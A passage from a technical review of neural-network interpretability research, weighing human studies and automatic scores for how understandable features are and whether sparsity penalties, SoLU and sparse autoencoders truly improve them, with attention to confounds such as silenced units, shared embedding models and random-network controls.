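| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
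| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. ViT-B's lead on pointing depends partly on the heatmap method. With a different method and the same clicks, ViT-B was still first, but only by 73.8 to 72.4 over DINOv3, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

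People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. Evidently, people can find a feature clear even when they misunderstand it. This is a reason to distrust studies in which researchers look at a few filters and judge them interpretable, as several studies of training penalties did.

### Focal activations and the earlier null result

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that could explain the differences between the models. Accuracy at classifying images did not, and neither did performance on two other vision tasks. The strongest predictor was how focal a model's features were, meaning how far their activation was concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with n pixels, they measured this as

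focality = (√n − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√n − 1)

The result is 0 if every pixel has the same value and 1 if all the activation is in one pixel. With four pixels, a heatmap of 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 0.59.

Across the six models, focality correlated with pointing scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The researchers suggest that a focal feature gives people something specific to look at, such as an object part, but with a diffuse one they have to guess what the active regions have in common.

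This link does not seem to come from how the clicks were scored. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5 × m, where m is the fraction of heatmap pixels below the average, or 0.40 when that fraction is 70%. Focal heatmaps usually have more pixels below the average, so random clicks would give focal features lower scores. Plausibility is more open to doubt because it uses crops around the peak, which capture a focal feature better than a diffuse one. Agreement avoids that problem because it is calculated without the images.

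The larger weakness is that the study covers only six models. The paper reports about 33 correlations between interpretability scores and other properties, so one or two would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Models with focal features may also differ in other ways that help people understand them. For instance, the scores also correlated with coarse agreement between the models and human judgments of which objects are similar, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

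Comparing DINOv3 with DINOv2 comes closest to an experiment on focality, because DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features. DINOv3 scored 8.6 points higher on pointing, but the two models also differ in other ways, including image patch size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training objective.

The 2026 result does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 finding that local contrast did not predict people's scores, because the two studies measured different things. A feature map with many scattered spots has high local contrast without being focal. The 2023 study also averaged contrast over all the validation images, most of which may not contain what a unit detects, while the 2026 study used the nine photographs that activated each feature most strongly.

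A simpler explanation may be that participants saw heatmaps in the 2026 study but only whole photographs in the 2023 study. Without heatmaps, they could not tell whether a unit responded to one small spot or to the entire scene, so they could hardly have benefited from focal activation even if it does help people understand units. It could also matter that the 2023 study compared single units within convolutional networks, whereas the 2026 study compared the average autoencoder features of whole transformers, since a property can distinguish between models without distinguishing between the features of any one model.

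The 2026 study also provides little evidence on how often a feature should fire. Focality measures how activation spreads within an image, while HAF and the share of silent images measure how it varies between images. For example, a wheel detector could be active in only a small spot of each image, but on half the images in a collection. The researchers also excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches, so they did not test whether people find such features harder to understand.

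Among the training methods for convolutional networks, these results are most relevant to the part-template loss of Zhang and colleagues, which favours a single compact peak in a filter's map. But the mask in their networks would by itself make the map more focal, so a more focal map would not prove that people understood the filter better.

### Softmax Linear Units

The closest human test of sparsity built into a network during training comes from language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the fully connected layers of transformers so that the neurons in a layer compete with one another. The function is

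SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about 4, 0, 0 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, each output is only 0.25. A feature carried by one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons becomes much weaker. During training, this favors putting each feature in its own neuron.

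On its own, the change made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30% to 50% smaller. After the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of the whole layer to a standard spread, models of every size performed about as well as ordinary ones.

Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the new model and 60 from an ordinary one. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading roughly 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

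The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in the four smaller model sizes, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest, which has 50 billion parameters. This last increase is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

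Because the ratings were blind, this is stronger evidence than a researcher's impression of a few chosen filters, and the ordinary models are well-matched controls. But part of the gain may come from the extra layer normalisation rather than the competition between neurons. A 16-layer model with that normalisation and an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two.

The researchers also worried that the new function had hidden some features. When no neuron is strongly active, all the outputs are small, but layer normalisation enlarges them again. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still reach the next layer, although it is barely visible in the activations the raters saw.

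To look for such features, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check covered only one neuron and was not blind, but its result fits the explanation. The change may have made some features easier to understand and others harder to find. The researchers still considered it an improvement, because they could now understand neurons in early layers that they could not understand before.

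They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their test. It used only the strongest activations, and a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly but several others when it fires weakly. They had hoped that neurons with clear strong activations would also have clear weak ones, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially when researchers train models to have clear strong activations. This is a form of Goodhart's law, since the training can improve the part of a neuron's behaviour that the raters see without improving the rest.

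Tests with images have the same limitation if people see only the images that activate a unit most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose asking people whether a concept is present in images from the unit's whole activation range, then correlating the answers with the unit's activations. Labelling every image would cost about $600 for one unit and one explanation, so they choose the most informative images and correct for raters' mistakes, which together cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

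*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes competition between neurons further, with language models that keep only the strongest activations in a layer. On an automatic test where guessing scores 0.5, their neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The researchers also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, but the comparison between models relies on the automatic scores, not blind human ratings.

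### No human test of selectivity penalties found

A targeted literature search found no experiment in which people tried to predict, locate or describe the filters of a convolutional network trained with a selectivity penalty. So the claim that these penalties help people understand filters depends on indirect evidence.

Liang and colleagues present class-specific filters as a way to bring a network's representations closer to human concepts, but their definition of an ideal set of filters depends on how well the network classifies images, not on whether people understand the filters.

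Cost is probably not the main obstacle. The 2023 study used 63 participants per network in each condition and paid them $2.79 each, or about $176 in total before platform fees and rejected responses. Testing ten networks at that rate would cost under $2,000, before the same extra costs. The 84 units per network were meant to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points between two networks. Detecting a smaller difference would require more units.

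Units would need to be chosen carefully, because penalties can produce filters that never activate. No images strongly activate these filters, so there would be none to show people, but leaving the filters out could make the penalised network look better simply because it has fewer working filters. People might also fail to recognise a pattern in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ImageNet, including those of Liang and colleagues, would avoid this problem.

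## Sparsity penalties judged by automatic interpretability scores

Researchers have scored filters trained with sparsity penalties automatically instead of testing them with people. A second vision model compares the images that activate a unit most, and the unit scores higher when those images are more alike. Sparsity penalties improve these scores in almost every experiment. However, the average score can also rise because units that were hard to interpret have stopped activating, or because units respond to a narrower set of nearly identical photographs.

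### How the scores work

A model such as CLIP or DINOv2 turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

Automatic interpretability scores grew out of the two-choice test. Klindt and colleagues automated a similar test in 2023, and in 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues developed a score in which a model of image similarity replaces the human participants. More recent scores measure the similarity of a unit's images directly, without a choice between two photographs.

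Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each of a unit's most activating images to the region the unit responds to, then embed the crops. Clarity is the average similarity of the crops:

clarity = sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs / number of pairs

Here vᵢ is the embedding of crop i. For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm first sorts the crops into two groups:

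polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of embeddings in group 1, sum of embeddings in group 2)

Redundancy describes a whole layer. If θₖ is the average embedding of unit k's crops, then

redundancy = average over all units k of the highest cos(θₖ, θⱼ) with any other unit j

Suppose 25 of a unit's 50 crops show digital clocks and the other 25 show cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. The unit's clarity is 0.44 and its polysemanticity is 0.88. A second unit, in which every pair of crops has a similarity of 0.44, has the same clarity. But splitting its crops into equal halves gives a polysemanticity of 0.05, because the halves have the same content.

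A single odd crop can also make polysemanticity very high. If 49 crops have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and the fiftieth has a similarity of 0.05 to the rest, clarity is 0.58. If the algorithm then puts the odd crop in its own group, polysemanticity is 0.94. A value near 90% therefore does not prove that a unit has two meanings.

Dreyer and colleagues also warn that units that respond to similar images may have different functions. A unit for zebra stripes and a unit for fish stripes look redundant, but a network may need both to tell the animals apart.

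### What the user studies tested

Dreyer and colleagues checked the measures in three studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, none of which tested redundancy itself. In the clarity study, workers rated how easy it was to see a common theme in a unit's ten top crops, and chose the clearer of two units. In the polysemanticity study, they said how many themes they saw in 20 crops. In the similarity study, they saw three grids of ten crops, two from one unit and one from another, and had to find the odd one out.

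The measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, people were right 85.6% of the time, while comparing the embeddings gave the right grid over 97% of the time. The researchers note that these workers often hurry, so their score may understate what people can do.

They also discarded answers from workers who did badly on the control questions, keeping 218 of 306 sets. In the similarity study, they kept only 59 of 108. Removing careless answers is sensible, but it means the correlations describe only the more accurate workers.

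These correlations are good for a measure of how coherent a unit's top images look, but they don't show that people can predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Colin and colleagues found that people can be confident about features they misunderstand.

### The L1 penalty and dropout experiments

Dreyer and colleagues then used the measures to compare ways of training. They trained four convolutional networks on 26 ImageNet classes and added an L1 penalty, which charges for the size of activations, to the layer before the output:

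total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum of activations / number of non-zero activations)

As written, this penalty is the average activation of the active units, so silencing a weak unit can raise it. For example, activations of 4, 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2, and silencing one of the weak units raises it to 2.5. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and the number of active units contributes nothing to that gradient because it changes only in jumps. The penalty therefore pushes all active units down equally hard, and the weakest reach zero first.

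The table compares networks trained without the penalty (λ = 0) and with it (λ = 80). All values are percentages.

| Network | Clarity, λ = 0 | Clarity, λ = 80 | Polysemanticity, λ = 0 | Polysemanticity, λ = 80 | Redundancy, λ = 0 | Redundancy, λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 84.4 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 83.3 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 52.9 |
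| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 | 48.0 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

The penalty gave better scores in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although polysemanticity in the plain VGG-13 barely changed. In the other comparison, redundancy rose in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation. The gains in clarity are unlikely to be due to chance, because the penalty raised clarity by 8.7 to 15.2 percentage points, while clarity ranged only from 44.3% to 47.7% across the ordinary ResNet-50s in these experiments.

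In the penalised ResNet-50, clarity averages 56.4% and polysemanticity 87.7%. If the clustering had always produced two equal groups, clarity could not have exceeded about 55% at that polysemanticity, even if the crops within each group were identical. The algorithm must therefore often have separated a few odd crops from the rest, so the polysemanticity figure probably overstates how many units have two distinct meanings.

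Dropout at a rate of 40% had a weaker and less consistent effect.

| Network | Clarity, no dropout | Clarity, dropout | Polysemanticity, no dropout | Polysemanticity, dropout | Redundancy, no dropout | Redundancy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
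| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 | 39.6 | 84.7 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 81.6 |

The ResNets hardly changed. The VGG networks became clearer but more redundant, as Morcos and colleagues' account of dropout would predict.

The L1 results are the best evidence for sparsity penalties in convolutional networks. The networks compared were trained the same way apart from the penalty, the gains in clarity are large, and people's ratings support clarity as a measure for ordinary units. But nobody checked whether clarity still agrees with people's ratings after the penalty has pushed activations down. The user studies name only standard versions of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained without the penalty. The results also do not list the networks' accuracy, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unclear.

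Clarity may also largely measure how closely a unit follows the class labels. A ResNet-50 trained only to tell animals from objects had a clarity of 29.8%, compared with 44.3% for one trained to distinguish all the classes. That difference is about as large as the penalty's biggest effect.

The number of images used also favours class detectors. Dreyer and colleagues used each unit's 50 most activating images, and ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If the top images came from the validation set, a perfect flamingo detector's 50 images would all show flamingos, while a perfect fur detector's would show many kinds of animal and get a lower score.

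### When unclear units fall silent

Before computing the scores, Dreyer and colleagues removed "dead" units, whose relevance to the network's output stayed below 0.5% on every test image. They do not report how many units remained.

The number matters because removing unclear units raises the average. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 40 with a clarity of 0.7 and 60 with a clarity of 0.3, so the average is 0.46. If a penalty silences 40 of the unclear units, the average of the remaining 60 rises to 0.57, although no unit has become clearer. This rise is about the same size as the plain VGG-13's.

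Redundancy would probably fall too, since each remaining unit has fewer others to resemble. The ResNet-34 had 512 units in the penalised layer but only 26 classes to distinguish, so it may have needed far fewer units. A small set of units, each selective for a different class, would have high clarity and low redundancy, which is what the table shows for that network.

The simplest control is to report how many units survive and how many exceed a fixed clarity threshold. In the example, 40 units exceed 0.5 both before and after the penalty. Researchers could also compare the scores of an equal number of units from each network, choosing those most relevant to the output. Without either control, readers cannot tell from the published averages how much of the gain comes from units becoming clearer and how much from units dropping out.

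### A score that weights every image

Researchers have also tested sparsity penalties on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features. Many of these studies use a score from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score uses the whole image collection instead of only the top images. It scales a unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, then weights each pair of images by the product of their activations:

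monosemanticity = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the scaled activation for image i, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and the sums cover all pairs. Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.1. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both, the score is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. (The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs instead. Units that rarely fire could then never score close to 1, as many of theirs do.)

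Pach and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of 71 people on 1,000 questions. For each question, participants saw the 16 most activating images for each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 93.5% when the two units' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, close to guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1.

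In the CLIP model studied, the highest-scoring ordinary unit in each layer scored only 0.01. Autoencoders with no more features than the layer had units contained features that scored between 0.57 and 0.86. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the scaling puts ordinary units at a disadvantage.

If an ordinary unit's activations over 50,000 images follow a normal distribution, then after scaling, an average image has about half the weight of the strongest one, and the 50 most active images supply less than 0.2% of the total weight. The score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs, whatever the most active images show. An autoencoder feature is exactly zero for most images, so those images don't affect its score. A fairer comparison would set an ordinary unit's weaker activations to zero until it is active on as few images as the feature.

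Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about ordinary units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Pach and colleagues' score does not separate them, and the two results concern different kinds of model, so they do not directly conflict. But if Cammarata's estimate also held for convolutional networks, sparsity penalties would have much less to fix than the scores suggest.

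*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports less favourable results. It examines neurons that respond in nearly the same way in independently trained models. These shared neurons become more selective as models grow, but their number rises only as about the 0.5 to 0.7 power of the total number of neurons. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones. The other neurons remain less selective. The more favourable finding could also be true, since a neuron can have one main function without having a counterpart in another model.

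### Sparsity penalties on sparse autoencoders

A common design, the Top-k autoencoder, keeps only the k most active features for each image and sets the rest to zero. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) tested whether it could still benefit from a sparsity penalty. They tried two penalties, both applied to the activations before the top k are selected.

The first penalty adds up the activations that miss the top k, so a feature learns to respond either strongly or hardly at all. The second is a ratio:

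penalty = sum of activations / √(sum of squared activations)

Activations of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an L1/L2 norm ratio of 2, while activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a ratio of 1. Doubling every activation doesn't change the ratio, so penalising it favours concentrating activity in a few features but doesn't reward shrinking all of them equally.

The autoencoders had 8,192 features and were trained on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. The table gives the average monosemanticity for k = 32 on ImageNet and on Open Images, a more varied collection.

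| Embeddings and images | No penalty | First penalty | Second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.265 |

The first penalty raised the score in all 18 combinations of model, images and k, and the autoencoders reconstructed the embeddings about as well as before. Scores varied by at most 0.003 between training runs, so the gains are not noise. But 16 of the 18 gains are smaller than 0.1, and people in Pach and colleagues' study barely agreed with the score when two features differed by that little. An average over thousands of features can still show a real improvement even if a person comparing two of them would not notice a difference.

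Dead features do not explain these gains, because few features died. Each penalty applies only to features that make the top k for at least one image in the batch. Without this restriction, the first penalty killed as many as 2,514 of the 8,192 features, compared with 40 with it. SemanticLens's L1 penalty has no such restriction, which is another reason to count the surviving units in those networks.

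Another problem is that Jacquier and colleagues measured similarity with the same model whose embeddings the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct. They also chose the penalty strength that gave the highest monosemanticity on a separate set of images without worsening reconstruction.

Each autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, so images that activate it strongly must be somewhat similar in that space. If two images each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the feature's direction and nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A penalty that makes a feature follow its direction more strictly can therefore raise an interpretability score based on this similarity, even if the direction means nothing to a person.

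The control is to measure similarity with a different model, as Pach and colleagues did when they scored CLIP's features with DINOv2. Class labels are an even more independent check. Jacquier and colleagues calculated class purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. At k = 32, the first penalty raised purity from 0.220 to 0.278 for CLIP, from 0.285 to 0.310 for SigLIP2 and from 0.244 to 0.384 for the ViT. They did not use labels to train the autoencoders or to choose the penalty strength, so the shared model cannot explain these gains. But purity, like precision, does not count the images of a class that fail to activate the feature.

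Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, show that the score can also be too low. They adapted the score to a clothing recommender, tuned their autoencoders to maximise it, and measured similarity in the same embedding space the autoencoders had learned from. One feature responded consistently to women's clothing but scored only 0.076, near the bottom of a range that reached 0.201, because the items were spread widely across that space. Broad visual concepts such as "red" or "striped" could also score low for this reason, and a researcher who relied on the score would discard them.

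### Narrow features and favourable samples

The best features in Pach and colleagues' widest autoencoders score 1.00, which requires images that DINOv2 treats as practically identical. Even features for close-up pictures of koalas and for hockey score only 0.9. A feature could reach 1.00 by responding to a handful of near-duplicate photographs, which would make its function obvious but of little use for explaining the network. The widest autoencoders also have 64 times as many features as the layer has units, and the top score is likely to rise with the number of features. Across all features, scores fell once the autoencoder was more than about four times as wide as the layer.

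Stricter sparsity has a similar drawback. Keeping one feature per image gave higher monosemanticity overall, but the autoencoder captured only 31.3% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 74.9% when it kept 50.

To detect this kind of narrowing, researchers can remove near-duplicate images before scoring. They can also measure recall, for instance how many koala pictures activate the koala feature. A penalty that splits one koala feature into ten, each for a different pose, would raise the average score but lower the recall of every feature.

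Recall matters for convolutional networks too, as an example from Dreyer and colleagues' dropout experiment shows. One unit in the ordinary VGG-13 responded to both feathers and sunsets. The most similar unit in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers and would be easier to name. But the comparison does not show whether another unit in the dropout network responds to sunsets or the network no longer represents them.

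Scores based only on top images also leave weaker activations untested, which Elhage and colleagues came to see as a weakness of their own test. Sampling images from the whole activation range controls for this. For each selected feature, Jacquier and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated it most strongly, ten from the middle of the range and the ten that activated it most weakly. The weakest images still showed the same concept with the first penalty, but often did not without it. They chose most of the features by ranks fixed in advance, to avoid picking favourable cases, but all of these ranks were in the top 5% by monosemanticity. A random sample would have shown whether typical features also improved.

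Selection is even stronger in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trains small networks on CLIP embeddings. The researchers ranked the units by the CLIP similarity of their top 20 images and evaluated only the highest-ranked ones. A language model wrote an explanation for each of these units from captions of its 20 images. Two language models then classified the explanations as fitting the same captions in 83% and 82% of cases.

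Those percentages describe only the most coherent units. The test also included no images that left the unit inactive, so an overly broad explanation could get a perfect score. Scoring randomly chosen units and adding images that don't activate them would correct these problems.

An average interpretability score can mislead even if it includes every feature, because some features are active far more than others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders for language models. They found that the most dominant features, those with the largest share of the total activation on an input, were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some autoencoders.

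If 90 features score 0.8 and ten score 0.3, the plain average is 0.75. But if the ten unclear features supply 60% of the activation, the average weighted by activation is only 0.50. Zhang and Wang also found that sparser autoencoders tended to have more dominant features. This held for 17 of the 18 groups they compared in the language model GPT-2 Small. They ask whether sparsity separates concepts or mainly suppresses weaker features while a few strong ones supply more of the activation. The same question applies to Jacquier and colleagues' penalties, particularly the second, which is designed to concentrate activity. The averages they report count every feature equally, and weighting features by activation would help to answer the question.

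### Random networks and shortcuts

A high score should also depend on what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models had similar automatic interpretability scores.

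A likely reason is that a random network still responds the same way each time it receives the same word. An autoencoder can recover a feature for that word, and a language model can easily explain it, even though the feature did not come from training. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend using random networks as a routine control and measuring how abstract the features are.

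This result comes from text transformers, so it does not show that clarity has the same weakness in convolutional networks. The search for shared neurons in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* passes the test, since it found few matches between untrained networks. A control for a selectivity penalty would score an untrained network of the same design, with its activations cut off so that its units fire as rarely as those of the penalised network. If the untrained units also score well, sparse firing accounts for part of the result.

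Scores that rely on written explanations have another weakness, because the way researchers build the test can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) studied this in fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the explanation. Passages that do not activate the feature serve as negative examples.

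In the stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the wrong answers averaged 3.6 marks and the right ones 1.9. A rule that counted marks without using the explanation reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. This rule was given in advance the number of marks in the wrong answers. A version without that information reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

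Chen found no sign that the language models had counted marks, and did not show that any published ranking of features or methods was wrong. But a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher. Chen therefore recommends reporting the best such rule alongside each score, and checking that the score collapses when researchers shuffle the explanations between features. One scorer passed the second check on passages cut at random places. Its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one.

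The two-choice test for images has a similar flaw, because participants can answer by elimination. Developers can exploit such flaws to make a network look more interpretable than it is, so their own scores need independent checks.

Researchers could adapt Chen's first control to the clarity score by taking random photographs of a single class, without reference to the unit, cropping them in the same way and calculating their average similarity. If the units of a penalised network score no higher than these random sets, their clarity shows only that they respond to one class, which a class selectivity score could have measured without a second vision model.
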